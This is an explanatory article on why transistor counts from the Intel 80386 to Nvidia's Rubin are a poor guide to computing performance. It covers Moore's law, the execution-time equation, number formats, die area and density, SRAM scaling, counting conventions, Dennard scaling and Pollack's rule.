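# Transistor counts and computing power since the Intel 80386, and why the count is a poor guide to performance

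## What a transistor does and what computer performance means

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries a circuit of transistors, which are microscopic electronic switches. A chip's transistor count is the number of transistors its maker reports, and people often use it as a rough measure of how powerful the chip is. Intel's 80386, a processor for personal computers, had 275,000 transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *80386 microprocessor, Intel, 1985*. Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026) gives a count of 336 billion for Rubin, the company's processor for artificial intelligence. The count rose by a factor of about 1.2 million in 41 years, doubling roughly every two years. That pace is known as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, who described the trend in 1965.

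No comparable figure exists for how much faster computers became over the same period. Rubin's peak speed varies by a factor of about 1,000 depending on the kind of arithmetic. The 80386 had no circuits for arithmetic on fractional numbers and left that work to software or a companion chip, so for much of what Rubin does, the two chips' speeds can't be compared directly. Whether growth in transistor count is a fair guide to growth in speed depends on what transistors do in a chip and what is meant by speed.

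### From switches to logic and memory

A transistor has a source, a drain and a gate. The voltage on the gate determines whether current can flow between the source and the drain. Modern processors use CMOS, which combines two types of transistor. An NMOS transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a PMOS transistor conducts when its gate voltage is low. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0.

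Ken Shirriff's *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (2024) traces circuits of this kind in photographs of the 80386's silicon. A simple one is the NAND gate, which has two inputs, one output and four transistors. Two PMOS transistors sit side by side between the output and the power supply, and two NMOS transistors sit in a chain between the output and ground. When both inputs are 1, the chain conducts and pulls the output down to 0. When either input is 0, the chain breaks and a PMOS transistor pulls the output up to 1.

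Designers can build any logical function, including arithmetic, from NAND gates alone. A circuit that adds two bits and a carry takes about 24 transistors, and 32 such circuits in a row add two 32-bit numbers. Multiplication takes more transistors, roughly 3,000 for 8-bit numbers and 9,000 for 16-bit numbers, so a designer who halves the length of the numbers can fit about three multipliers in the place of one.

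Transistors also store data. An inverter is a pair of transistors that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Two inverters connected in a loop keep one bit for as long as the power is on. Two more transistors connect the loop to the wires used to read and write it, which makes six for a standard cell of static RAM (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors. Main memory uses dynamic RAM, which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. Dynamic RAM is slower but fits far more bits into the same area.

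Designers choose how many transistors to use for each bit or gate. In *The absurdly complicated circuitry for the 386 processor's registers* (2025), Shirriff found that the 80386's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on, use 8, 10 or 14 transistors for each bit. The extra transistors let the processor read one register while it writes another, read two at once, or copy a value directly from the register below. The chip also had an eight-transistor NAND gate that computes the same result as the four-transistor version but delivers twice the current, which helps when the output has to drive a long wire. The same number of transistors can therefore provide quite different amounts of logic and storage.

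### Chips, cores and caches

A die is a single piece of silicon carrying a circuit, and a package is the housing that connects one or more dies to the rest of the computer. Rubin's package contains two large compute dies with a fast link between them. It also contains 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips beside the processor. According to the technology site Wccftech, that memory has another 2.5 trillion transistors, or about one per bit. Nvidia's count of 336 billion excludes them.

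A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named by a length. The first 80386 was made on a 1.5-micrometre node, and that was the actual length of the channel under a transistor's gate. A present-day name such as "3 nm" no longer matches the size of any one feature.

A clock signal keeps the processor's circuits in step, and each tick is one cycle. The 80386 ran at up to 16 million cycles per second (16 MHz) at launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Intel i386 turns 40 years old*. High-end processors now run at several billion (several GHz). A core is the part of a processor that carries out a stream of instructions. Because main memory is slow, a small SRAM memory close to the core, called a cache, keeps copies of frequently used data. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reported that accessing main memory took more than 100 cycles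 on most computers of the time, compared with two or three for the nearest cache.

Caches also use transistors. Vera, the general-purpose processor that Nvidia sells alongside Rubin, has 162 megabytes of cache that all its cores share. At six transistors per bit, that cache's storage cells alone would need nearly 8 billion transistors, about as many as in 28,000 complete 80386s.

Vera is a central processing unit (CPU) with 88 cores, each able to work through long and varied sequences of instructions. Rubin is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip originally developed for computer games that applies the same operation to many numbers at once. It has 224 "streaming multiprocessors", which are loosely comparable to cores. These contain 896 Tensor Cores, which multiply blocks of numbers (matrices). Most of the arithmetic in AI is matrix multiplication.

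### Performance as work over time

Performance is the amount of work a computer does per unit of time on a stated task. The task has to be stated because it can determine which of two computers is faster. Suppose computer A runs one program in 1 second and a second program in 1,000 seconds, while computer B takes 10 seconds and 100 seconds. Each is ten times faster than the other on one of the programs. B finishes both in 110 seconds, compared with 1,001 for A, but A is still the better choice for someone who runs only the first program. *Comparing and summarizing benchmark performance*, a set of University of Washington course notes, therefore defines a computer as faster than another "if it executes the same set of programs in less time".

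Engineers have long argued over whether a single number can describe a computer's performance. James Smith, in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), called using one number among the more controversial subjects in the field, but accepted that people would go on comparing machines that way. Comparison has become harder since then as chips have become more specialised. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Comparing Processors Is So Difficult* argues that two processors can now be compared only on a particular application. Even that result can change when programmers improve the software, even if the hardware stays the same.

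The time one task takes is also distinct from throughput, the number of tasks a machine finishes in a given period. A second core lets a web server answer two requests at once, which may double its throughput without shortening each visitor's wait. Time per task matters to a researcher who needs the result of one simulation before starting the next, while a search company deciding how many servers to buy cares mostly about throughput.

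Peak performance is the most a chip could do in theory, with every unit busy in every cycle, and sustained performance is what it does on a real workload. Utilisation is sustained performance as a share of peak, and it can be low even in ordinary processors. At peak, IBM's Power 7 could complete six instructions per cycle and Intel's Pentium could complete four, but the National Research Council reported that sophisticated cores like these averaged slightly more than one on many programs. That puts the Power 7's utilisation below a quarter on those programs. Some instructions have to wait for the results of earlier ones or for data from memory, and a chip has to slow down when it passes a set temperature. Nvidia has a commercial reason to advertise peak figures, but it says in *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* (2026) that "peak compute alone is not enough" for AI systems that work through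 many steps.

### The execution-time equation

For one core running one program, three quantities determine the time:

**time = instructions × cycles per instruction ÷ clock rate**

The number of instructions depends on the program, the processor's instruction set and the compiler (the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions). Cycles per instruction is an average that includes cycles in which the core waits. The clock rate is the number of cycles per second.

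A program of 2 billion instructions takes 2 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 1.5 seconds on a 2 GHz processor that averages 1.5 cycles per instruction. On a 3 GHz processor that averages 3 cycles per instruction, it takes 2 × 3 ÷ 3 = 2 seconds, even though the clock runs 50% faster. If a better compiler cuts the program to 1.6 billion instructions and the average stays at 1.5 cycles, the time on the 2 GHz processor falls to 1.2 seconds with no change to the chip.

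Transistor count can affect performance only through the three quantities in the equation. Designers can spend transistors on caches and on circuits that work on several instructions at once, which lowers the cycles per instruction. They can also add instructions that process several numbers at once, which lowers the instruction count. Smaller transistors can switch faster and allow a higher clock rate, but that gain comes from their size, not their number. How much any of this helps depends on the program.

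Some transistors add nothing to speed. The 80386 belongs to Intel's x86 family, whose later members still run software written for earlier ones. In the 1980s Intel arranged the family's registers for fractional numbers as a stack, which makes some registers harder for a program to reach than others. According to the National Research Council, later x86 chips used many transistors to present that stack to software, and more to undo it internally so that faster techniques could work.

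For years the press and chip advertising treated clock rate as if it were performance. The Council called this misleading because many other things affect performance. Unlike clock rate, transistor count is not a term in the performance equation, so one would expect it to be a worse guide unless designers turn transistors into speed in a very regular way.

### FLOP/s and number formats

Work in scientific computing and AI is usually measured in floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s, and a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion. Peak FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic units multiplied by the operations each can finish per cycle and by the clock rate.

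A FLOP/s figure means little without its number format, which is how many bits each number has and how the chip uses them. FP64 uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 decimal digits, which many physical simulations need. FP32, FP16 and FP8 use 32, 16 and 8 bits. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, has only 16 possible patterns of bits to represent a value, but many AI models can tolerate such low precision. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers and less memory traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second.

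Nvidia gives Rubin a peak of 33 teraFLOP/s for FP64 "vector" arithmetic, which runs on the general arithmetic units, and 35 petaFLOP/s for NVFP4 on the Tensor Cores. The NVFP4 figure is dense, meaning that it counts only operations the chip carries out. Sparse figures are higher because they also count operations the chip skips when a number is zero. Nvidia also lists 200 teraFLOP/s for FP64 matrix multiplication, six times the vector rate. Rubin reaches this rate by running several passes of low-precision arithmetic and combining the results, so a software method accounts for much of the difference between the two FP64 peaks.

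### What would make the count a good proxy

Let N be a chip's transistor count and P its performance on some task. The count is a good proxy for performance if the ratio P ÷ N stays about the same across designs, years and tasks. Two chips with equal counts would then perform about equally, a chip with twice the transistors would perform about twice as well, and the choice of test program would not matter much.

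If performance per transistor rose at a steady rate, a forecaster could still make a usable estimate of performance from the transistor count and the year. The rate could also change over time, provided that all chips stayed close to the same curve. The count fails as a proxy when performance per transistor varies for reasons that can't be inferred from the count or the year.

A close correlation between transistor count and performance over four decades is weak evidence about whether the count is a good guide to performance. Both have grown enormously since 1985, and any two quantities that grow exponentially line up well on a logarithmic plot, even if they have little to do with each other. Comparing chips of the same age, or with the same count, is a stricter test because it removes the shared trend.

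Rubin and Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before it, make a small example. Both combine two compute dies in one package.

| | Blackwell | Rubin | Ratio | Ratio per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 208 billion | 336 billion | 1.62 | – |
| FP64 vector peak, teraFLOP/s | 40 | 33 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| FP32 vector peak, teraFLOP/s | 80 | 130 | 1.63 | 1.01 |
| NVFP4 dense peak, teraFLOP/s | 10,000 | 35,000 | 3.50 | 2.17 |

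In FP32 vector arithmetic, performance rose almost exactly in step with the transistor count, but performance per transistor roughly halved in FP64 and more than doubled in NVFP4. Nvidia explains the FP64 figure by saying that simulations which rely on vector arithmetic spend their time waiting for data, so more FP64 units would stand idle. These are all peak rates, and the spread in sustained performance could be different.

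## Published transistor counts from the 80386 to 2026

Chipmakers usually publish a transistor count as one rounded number and don't explain how they counted. These numbers are good enough to measure growth over four decades, because growth by a factor of a million is far larger than any disagreement over what to count. They are less reliable for comparing two chips, because a difference in counting rules can be as large as the difference between the chips.

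Intel lists transistor counts for many of its processors in a company timeline. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives counts and die areas for Nvidia's GPUs up to Blackwell. Nvidia hasn't published the area of Rubin's two compute dies, but HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts them at around 800 mm² each.

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Die area, mm² | Transistors per mm² |
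|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 104 | 2,600 |
| Intel 80486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | 173 | 6,900 |
| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 294 | 10,500 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 217 | 194,000 |
| Intel Core 2 Duo (2 cores) | 2006 | 291 million | 143 | 2.0 million |
| Intel Core i7, third generation (4 cores) | 2012 | 1.4 billion | 160 | 8.8 million |
| Nvidia Volta (GPU) | 2017 | 21 billion | 815 | 26 million |
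| Nvidia Ampere (GPU) | 2020 | 54 billion | 826 | 65 million |
| Nvidia Hopper (GPU) | 2022 | 80 billion | 814 | 98 million |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GPU) | 2024 | 208 billion | about 1,600 (two dies) | 130 million |
| Nvidia Rubin (GPU) | 2026 | 336 billion | about 1,600 (two compute dies) | 210 million |
| Nvidia Vera (CPU, 88 cores) | 2026 | 227 billion | not published | – |

Part of the increase from 1.4 billion transistors in 2012 to 21 billion in 2017 comes from comparing different kinds of chip. The 2012 figure is for the Core i7, a chip for personal computers, and the 2017 figure is for Volta, a data-centre GPU with a die five times as large. In 2012 Intel also sold the Xeon Phi, a 61-core processor with 5 billion transistors on 720 mm². Volta has 15 times as many transistors as the Core i7 but only about 4 times as many as the Xeon Phi.

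### Moore's law

Gordon Moore made his first forecast while director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) based his forecast on cost. For a simple circuit, the silicon and the package cost about the same however many components they hold, so each added component lowers the cost per component. But a chip with more components is more likely to have a fault, and beyond a certain number the cost per component starts to rise. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected this number to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, roughly doubling every year. His components included resistors and diodes as well as transistors, and he expected their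 number to double, not the chip's speed.

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, and the doubling had continued. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth in components per chip since 1959, a factor of about 65,000, into its causes. The largest chips had become about 20 times larger in area. Finer lines and narrower gaps between them had raised density about 32 times. Together these explained a factor of 640, and he attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness". Designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on isolating components from one another, and to make the components as small as the process allowed.

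Moore thought this third source of growth was nearly exhausted. The best memory chips already packed their components almost as tightly as possible, and he expected at most another factor of four from better packing. He saw no reason for the other two to slow down. He therefore forecast that the rate would fall to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version of Moore's law used now.

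Moore also expected chips with several million components within ten years. The 80386 came out ten years later with about a tenth of that. Moore was tracking the most complex chips of any kind, and the one he used for 1975 was a memory chip. Memory repeats one small cell many times and is easier to pack densely than a processor, so processors were well below his trend line even while their component counts grew at a similar rate.

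Many people give the doubling time as 18 months, including Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, a study of the specifications of more than 4,000 processors. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, Moore said he never gave that figure, and a period of about 24 months fits the following 40 years. If the 80386's count had doubled every 18 months, a chip of 2026 would have about 46 trillion transistors, nearly 140 times Rubin's 336 billion. Doubling every two years gives 408 billion, about 20% more than Rubin has.

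### Doubling times

The average doubling time between two chips is the number of years between them divided by the number of doublings:

**doubling time = years ÷ log₂(later count ÷ earlier count)**

Transistor counts doubled 20.2 times in the 41 years from the 80386 to Rubin, or once every 2.03 years. Other choices of chip give somewhat different results.

| From | To | Years | Growth | Doublings | Years per doubling |
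|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80386 | Rubin, whole package | 41 | 1,220,000 × | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| 80386 | Rubin, one die | 41 | 611,000 × | 19.2 | 2.1 |
| 80386 | Vera (CPUs only) | 41 | 825,000 × | 19.7 | 2.1 |
| 80386 | Core i7 of 2012 (CPUs only) | 27 | 5,100 × | 12.3 | 2.2 |
| Volta | Rubin, whole package | 9 | 16 × | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Volta | Rubin, one die | 9 | 8 × | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Over the full 41 years, the choice between counting a package or a die, or a GPU or a CPU, makes little difference. Halving the final count removes one of about 20 doublings and lengthens the doubling time by 5%. Over nine years, the same choice matters a great deal. The transistor counts of Nvidia's GPUs doubled every 2.3 years per package but only every 3 years per die. The slower rate is the better measure of manufacturing progress, because adding a second die raised the package count without improving the transistors.

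The CPU figures depend on a similar choice. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* describes Vera as a package of six dies. One die holds all the cores, and the others connect them to memory and the rest of the system. The 2012 Core i7 is a single die, and the doubling time up to that chip is 2.2 years.

A single unusual processor can change even the long-run doubling time. In 2020 Cerebras built a processor, the Wafer Scale Engine 2, from an entire wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into separate dies. It had 2.6 trillion transistors, nearly eight times as many as Rubin had six years later. From the 80386 to that processor, the count doubled every 1.5 years on average.

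### Density and area

A chip's transistor count is its transistor density multiplied by its die area. Between the 80386 and Rubin, density rose by a factor of about 79,000 and total area by a factor of about 15. Density accounts for 16.3 of the 20.2 doublings in transistor count, and area for the other 3.9. One of the area doublings came from Rubin's second die and the rest from larger dies. Density doubled about every two and a half years.

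If the 80386's area were divided equally among its transistors, each would have a square 19 micrometres on a side, including its share of the wiring and empty space. On Rubin, each side would be about 69 nanometres. TSMC, which manufactures Rubin, calls the process node "3 nm", which is 1/23 of that length.

Node names were once a good guide to density. Intel made the Pentium on a 0.8-micrometre node and the Pentium 4 on a 0.18-micrometre one. The space a transistor needs shrinks with the square of its length, so density should have risen by a factor of (0.8 ÷ 0.18)², or about 20, and it rose by a factor of 18. The same calculation from the Pentium 4's 180 nanometres to Rubin's nominal 3 nanometres gives a factor of 3,600, more than three times the actual rise of about 1,100.

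A denser manufacturing process can shrink a chip without raising its transistor count. Around 1987 Intel moved the 80386 from its 1.5-micrometre node to a 1-micrometre node. The transistor count didn't change and the processor remained essentially the same, but the die shrank from about 10 by 10 millimetres to about 6 by 6.5. A wafer could then hold about 344 dies instead of about 128, which made the chip cheaper.

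Sun and colleagues examined the same division between density and area in a much larger set of products, 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had released since 2000. Transistor counts were still growing exponentially in 2019, and smaller transistors were essential to that growth. But density grew too slowly to keep up with Moore's law, and growth in the largest GPU dies made up part of the difference.

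The researchers used only GPUs made by TSMC to analyze density, because manufacturers measure their nodes in different ways. Density varied little among chips made on the same node, even between AMD's designs and Nvidia's. A GPU's transistor count is therefore mostly determined by its node and die area, and adds little information for someone who already knows both.

### The limit on die size

Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned plate called a reticle and projecting the image onto one patch of the wafer at a time. On current machines the largest patch, and so the largest ordinary die, is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm². Volta, Ampere and Hopper all measure between 814 and 826 mm², so Nvidia has had almost no room to enlarge a single die since 2017.

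The 80386 met the same kind of limit at about an eighth of the size. Its die barely fitted the image field of Intel's lithography machine. The designers had planned an on-chip cache but dropped it partway through the project because there wasn't enough room. Better machines later allowed larger dies, and the Pentium's was nearly three times the size of the 80386's.

Large dies are also expensive because they are more likely to contain a defect. Suppose defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per unit of area. The chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−A × D). With one defect per 1,000 mm², about 90% of dies the size of the 80386's would have no defects, compared with 45% of 800 mm² dies and 20% of 1,600 mm² dies. A maker that builds two 800 mm² dies instead of one 1,600 mm² die can test them first and join only the good ones.

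Sun and colleagues expected GPU makers to combine several dies for this reason, as CPU makers already did. Nvidia did so with Blackwell in 2024. Tirumala and Wong explained that Nvidia still makes each die as large as the reticle allows, because communication is faster and uses less energy within a die than between dies. The link between Blackwell's two dies carries 10 terabytes per second, and software can treat the pair as one GPU.

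The effect is plain when each generation's growth is divided into area and density.

| Generation | Growth in transistors | Growth in total die area | Growth in density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta to Ampere | 2.6 × | 1.0 × | 2.5 × |
| Ampere to Hopper | 1.5 × | 1.0 × | 1.5 × |
| Hopper to Blackwell | 2.6 × | 2.0 × | 1.3 × |
| Blackwell to Rubin | 1.6 × | about 1.0 × | about 1.6 × |

Blackwell's proportional gain in transistor count over Hopper is as large as Ampere's over Volta. Nearly all of Ampere's gain came from higher density, while Blackwell's came mostly from adding a second die. Each Blackwell die has about 104 billion transistors, only 30% more than Hopper's 80 billion. TSMC made Hopper and Blackwell on closely related versions of one process, which left little room to increase density.

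The density figure for Rubin is less certain than those for the earlier GPUs. Industry analysts Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that Nvidia put the circuits that connect Rubin to other chips on small separate dies instead of on the two main ones. If the 336 billion transistors include those on the small dies, the main dies have fewer than 210 million per mm².

Adding more dies to a package could keep the count rising for some time, but HWCooling reports that Nvidia cancelled a planned package with four Rubin dies because of technical problems.

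### Why SRAM shrinks more slowly than logic

A new node shrinks some parts of a chip more than others. SRAM, the memory used in caches, has almost stopped shrinking. TSMC's densest SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres on both its 5 nm node and N3E, a widely used version of its 3 nm node. TSMC says logic is about 1.6 times as dense on N3E as on the 5 nm node.

Logic had more room to shrink than SRAM. A transistor on these nodes has one or more thin vertical silicon fins, and engineers have made logic gates smaller partly by using fewer fins per transistor and running fewer wires across each gate. The densest SRAM cells already used one fin per transistor, so their fin count couldn't be reduced.

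SRAM is also more sensitive to small manufacturing differences. The two inverters in each cell have to be closely matched for the cell to hold a bit reliably and still let the processor overwrite it. Smaller transistors differ more from one another by chance. A chip has hundreds of millions or billions of these cells, so even a very rare mismatch will occur somewhere on it.

As a result, the density gain from a new node depends on what the chip contains. If a die is half logic and half SRAM by area, and logic becomes 1.6 times as dense while SRAM stays the same, the design shrinks to 0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.5, or 81% of its former area. Overall density rises by 23%, compared with 60% for logic alone. A designer who keeps the die the same size can add many more arithmetic units but only a little more cache.

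In February 2025 TSMC reported an SRAM density of 38.1 megabits per mm² on its 2 nm node, roughly a tenth more than on its 3 nm node. At six transistors per bit, that is about 230 million transistors per mm², only slightly above the average for the whole of Rubin.

### What a count includes

The familiar figure of 275,000 for the 80386 differs from the number of transistors on the chip because makers usually count transistor sites, the places in the layout that could hold a transistor. They do this because the number of actual transistors depends on the data in the chip's read-only memory (ROM), which holds the small steps that make up each instruction. ROM stores its bits in a grid, and a place in the grid may have a transistor for a 1 and nothing for a 0.

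The 80386 has 285,000 transistor sites but only 181,000 physical transistors. The usual published count of 275,000 is probably the site count, rounded, so more than a third of the reported transistors don't exist. Using 181,000 shortens the doubling time from the 80386 to Rubin only slightly, from 2.03 years to 1.97, but it would raise any estimate of the 80386's performance per transistor by half.

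The share of transistors used for cache varies widely between designs. In Digital Equipment Corporation's last Alpha processor, cache took 90% of the transistors. Vera has 2 megabytes of private cache per core, according to Nvidia, in addition to the cache that all its cores share. At six transistors per bit, the storage cells in both kinds of cache use about 17 billion transistors, or 7% of the chip's 227 billion. The true share is somewhat higher, because caches also need circuits to find data and correct errors.

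Some of the transistors in a count are never used. Chu and colleagues report that Vera's main die has 91 cores, of which Nvidia uses 88. The spares let Nvidia sell dies with up to three defective cores. Nvidia labels its counts for Blackwell and Rubin "full chip", so they presumably also include units switched off in the finished product.

The largest discrepancy comes from HBM, which Nvidia leaves out of Rubin's count. Adding Wccftech's figure for it brings the total to about 2.8 trillion transistors, nearly 90% of them in memory. That total shortens the doubling time since the 80386 to 1.8 years. Nvidia's lower total is the fairer comparison, because the 80386's count also left out its main memory, which was on separate chips.

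Published totals for larger systems don't follow one rule on whether to count memory. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six trillion transistor Vera Rubin superchip for AI* describes a module of two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU. These three processors have 0.9 trillion transistors, and the total reaches six trillion only when the GPUs' HBM is included. Nvidia's total of 220 trillion for a rack of 72 Rubins, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), also depends on counting memory. The rack's GPUs and CPUs have only about 32 trillion.

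Nvidia gives 1.2 quadrillion transistors for a larger system, a group of 40 racks with 1,152 Rubin GPUs. This total must exclude the HBM on those GPUs, which would have 2.9 quadrillion by itself. Nvidia's figures work out to about 3 trillion transistors per GPU for the rack and 1 trillion per GPU for the larger system, although both use the same GPU.

Published transistor counts can differ even for a single CPU. GamesBeat's *Nvidia touts adoption for Vera CPU from world's tech leaders* (2026) gives 227 billion transistors for Vera and 64 billion for Grace, the CPU it replaced, which makes Vera's count 3.5 times as high. Chu and colleagues also give 227 billion for Vera but put that at 2.2 times Grace's count, which implies about 103 billion for Grace. Neither source explains how Grace's transistors were counted.

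### Chips without a published count

Many recent processors have no official transistor count. Sun and colleagues found that Intel had stopped publishing transistor counts and die areas with the seventh generation of its Core processors. They lacked crucial data on Intel's CPUs from 2014 onwards, so they had to limit their detailed analysis of density and die size to GPUs.

Their finding that CPU counts stayed on the earlier trend after the gap depends mostly on large new processors from AMD. Some of these, such as the Threadripper line, combine several dies in a package, and the researchers counted each package as one chip. For a graphics card with several separate GPUs, they counted only one GPU. Both choices are reasonable, since software can use a multi-die CPU as a single processor, but counting whole packages means that some of the continued growth may have come from packaging rather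 than denser silicon.

The CPUs that still have official counts aren't a representative sample. Apple gave 184 billion transistors for its M3 Ultra of 2025, which joins two dies and includes a large GPU. Vera is a data-centre processor on six dies. Neither is a close successor to the 80386, which was a single die for personal computers. Outsiders have to use die photographs and the typical density of the node to estimate the counts for Intel's own recent successors to that chip.

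## Theory: what smaller and more numerous transistors can deliver

From the 1970s to the mid-2000s, each new process node gave designers smaller transistors that also switched faster and used less power. Chips gained transistors and speed together, so the count looked like a measure of speed. Since then, clock rates have risen very little, while transistor counts have kept doubling. The speed gained from another doubling now depends on how much power the chip can use, how designers arrange the transistors and how much of a program can run in parallel.

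### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a designer shrinks a transistor and lowers its voltage in proportion. Suppose the designer divides the voltage and every length in the transistor, including the thickness of the insulation under the gate, by k. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) calls the resulting properties "very convenient".

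The gate and the silicon beneath it form a capacitor, which must charge before the transistor switches. Its capacitance is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulation. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by a factor of k, so the capacitance falls by a factor of k.

The current through the transistor is proportional to its width divided by its length, to the gate's capacitance per unit of area, and to the square of the voltage. Width divided by length doesn't change, capacitance per unit of area rises by a factor of k, and the square of the voltage falls by a factor of k², so the current falls by a factor of k.

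The delay is the time the current takes to move the charge, so it equals capacitance × voltage ÷ current. All three fall by a factor of k, so the delay does too, and the clock can run k times as fast.

The power a transistor uses is voltage × current, which falls by a factor of k². But k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so the power per unit of area stays the same. One process generation corresponds to a k of about 1.4.

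| Quantity | Effect of scaling by k | One generation (k ≈ 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulation thickness | ÷ k | 0.7 × |
| Voltage | ÷ k | 0.7 × |
| Delay | ÷ k | 0.7 × |
| Clock rate | × k | 1.4 × |
| Transistors per unit of area | × k² | 2 × |
| Power per transistor | ÷ k² | 0.5 × |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | 1 × |

A designer who followed this recipe could double the transistors on a die and run them all 40% faster without producing more heat.

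### The power equation and the end of Dennard scaling

Most of the power in a busy circuit goes into charging and discharging capacitors:

**dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency**

Activity is the average number of times per clock cycle that the circuit charges and discharges, and frequency is the clock rate. Voltage matters most because the equation squares it. Cutting the voltage by 10% reduces power by 19%, while cutting the clock rate by 10% reduces it by only 10%.

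A transistor also leaks a little current when it is off, and this leakage stopped designers from lowering the supply voltage any further. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and it switches slowly unless the supply voltage is well above that threshold. To lower the supply voltage without slowing the transistor, designers have to lower the threshold too. In a typical transistor, leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops, so a transistor with a threshold of 0.2 volts would leak about 100 times as much as one with a threshold of 0.4 volts.

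Dennard's theory left out leakage because it was negligible in the large transistors of 1974. The theory also assumed that manufacturers could keep thinning the insulation under the gate, but by the 2000s it was only a few atoms thick. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) puts the end of Dennard scaling at the 90 nm node, which Intel was using in 2004.

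Chipmakers had departed from strict Dennard scaling well before then. The 80386 used 5 volts on a 1.5-micrometre node. The Pentium 4 570J, a 90 nm processor that Intel introduced in November 2004, ran on 1.2 to 1.425 volts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* (2014). Lengths had shrunk about 17-fold between the two, so strict scaling would have cut the voltage to 0.3 volts.

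Chips had become much hotter as a result. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018) estimates that the power of microprocessors rose about a hundredfold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that processors of the early 1990s already produced more heat per unit of area than a kitchen hot plate. Better cooling made this increase possible for a while, but silicon has to stay below roughly 100 °C, and by the early 2000s makers couldn't remove much more heat at a reasonable cost.

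According to González, supply voltage fell by about 15% per generation, half the reduction that Dennard's scaling rules required. The power equation shows how different voltage reductions affect the power consumption of a fixed-size chip when its transistor count doubles and the capacitance per transistor falls by 30%.

| | Voltage falls 30% (Dennard) | Voltage falls 15% | Voltage stays the same |
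|---|---|---|---|
| Power with all transistors at 1.4 times the old clock rate | 1.0 × | 1.4 × | 2.0 × |
| Power with all transistors at the old clock rate | 0.7 × | 1.0 × | 1.4 × |
| Share of transistors that can run at 1.4 times the old clock rate on the old power | 100% | 69% | 50% |

With a fall of 15%, a designer can use all the new transistors within the old power budget only by keeping the clock rate the same. Clock rates did level off. The 570J ran at 3.8 GHz, and forecasts from 2002 were for 30 GHz by 2010.

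In *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, Hardavellas (2012) models a chip's total power as the sum of leakage and dynamic power, both proportional to the number of transistors. He reports that transistor counts had risen tenfold over the previous decade, while supply voltage had fallen by only 30%. Under Dennard's scaling rules, voltage falls by 68% when density increases tenfold.

Transistor counts have risen more than a thousandfold since the Core 2 Duo of 2006, continuing long after Dennard scaling ended, because designers found ways to keep most of the added transistors idle or slow at any given moment. Clock gating stops the clock in idle circuits, and power gating disconnects them from the supply, which also stops most of their leakage. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that counts could rise for decades only because heat per unit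 of area stayed constant, since a chip that kept adding transistors would otherwise melt, but this is true only if all the transistors switch at full speed.

### Pollack's rule

Designers can still spend extra transistors on making a core do more in each clock cycle. Fred Pollack, an engineer at Intel, observed that the gain is much smaller than the cost:

**performance of one core ∝ √(transistors in the core)**

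If a core grows from 100 million to 400 million transistors at the same clock rate, it runs a program about √4 = 2 times as fast, so its performance per transistor falls by half. Four separate cores of 100 million transistors each can do four times the work of the original, but only if there are four independent tasks. Nobody would put all of Rubin's 336 billion transistors into one core, but by this rule such a core would be about 1,100 times as fast as an 80386 at the same clock rate, with 1.2 million times the transistors.

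The rule is empirical, and benchmark records support it only approximately. González attributes it to the diminishing returns from enlarging many of a core's parts.

Caches are the simplest case. By a common rule of thumb, quadrupling a cache's size halves the number of times the core must go to main memory. Suppose a core spends an average of one cycle per instruction working and one waiting for memory. Quadrupling the cache cuts the wait to half a cycle, so the total falls from 2 cycles to 1.5 and the program runs 33% faster. Quadrupling it again brings the total to 1.25 cycles, a further gain of 20%, so a cache sixteen times as large makes the program only 1.6 times as fast.

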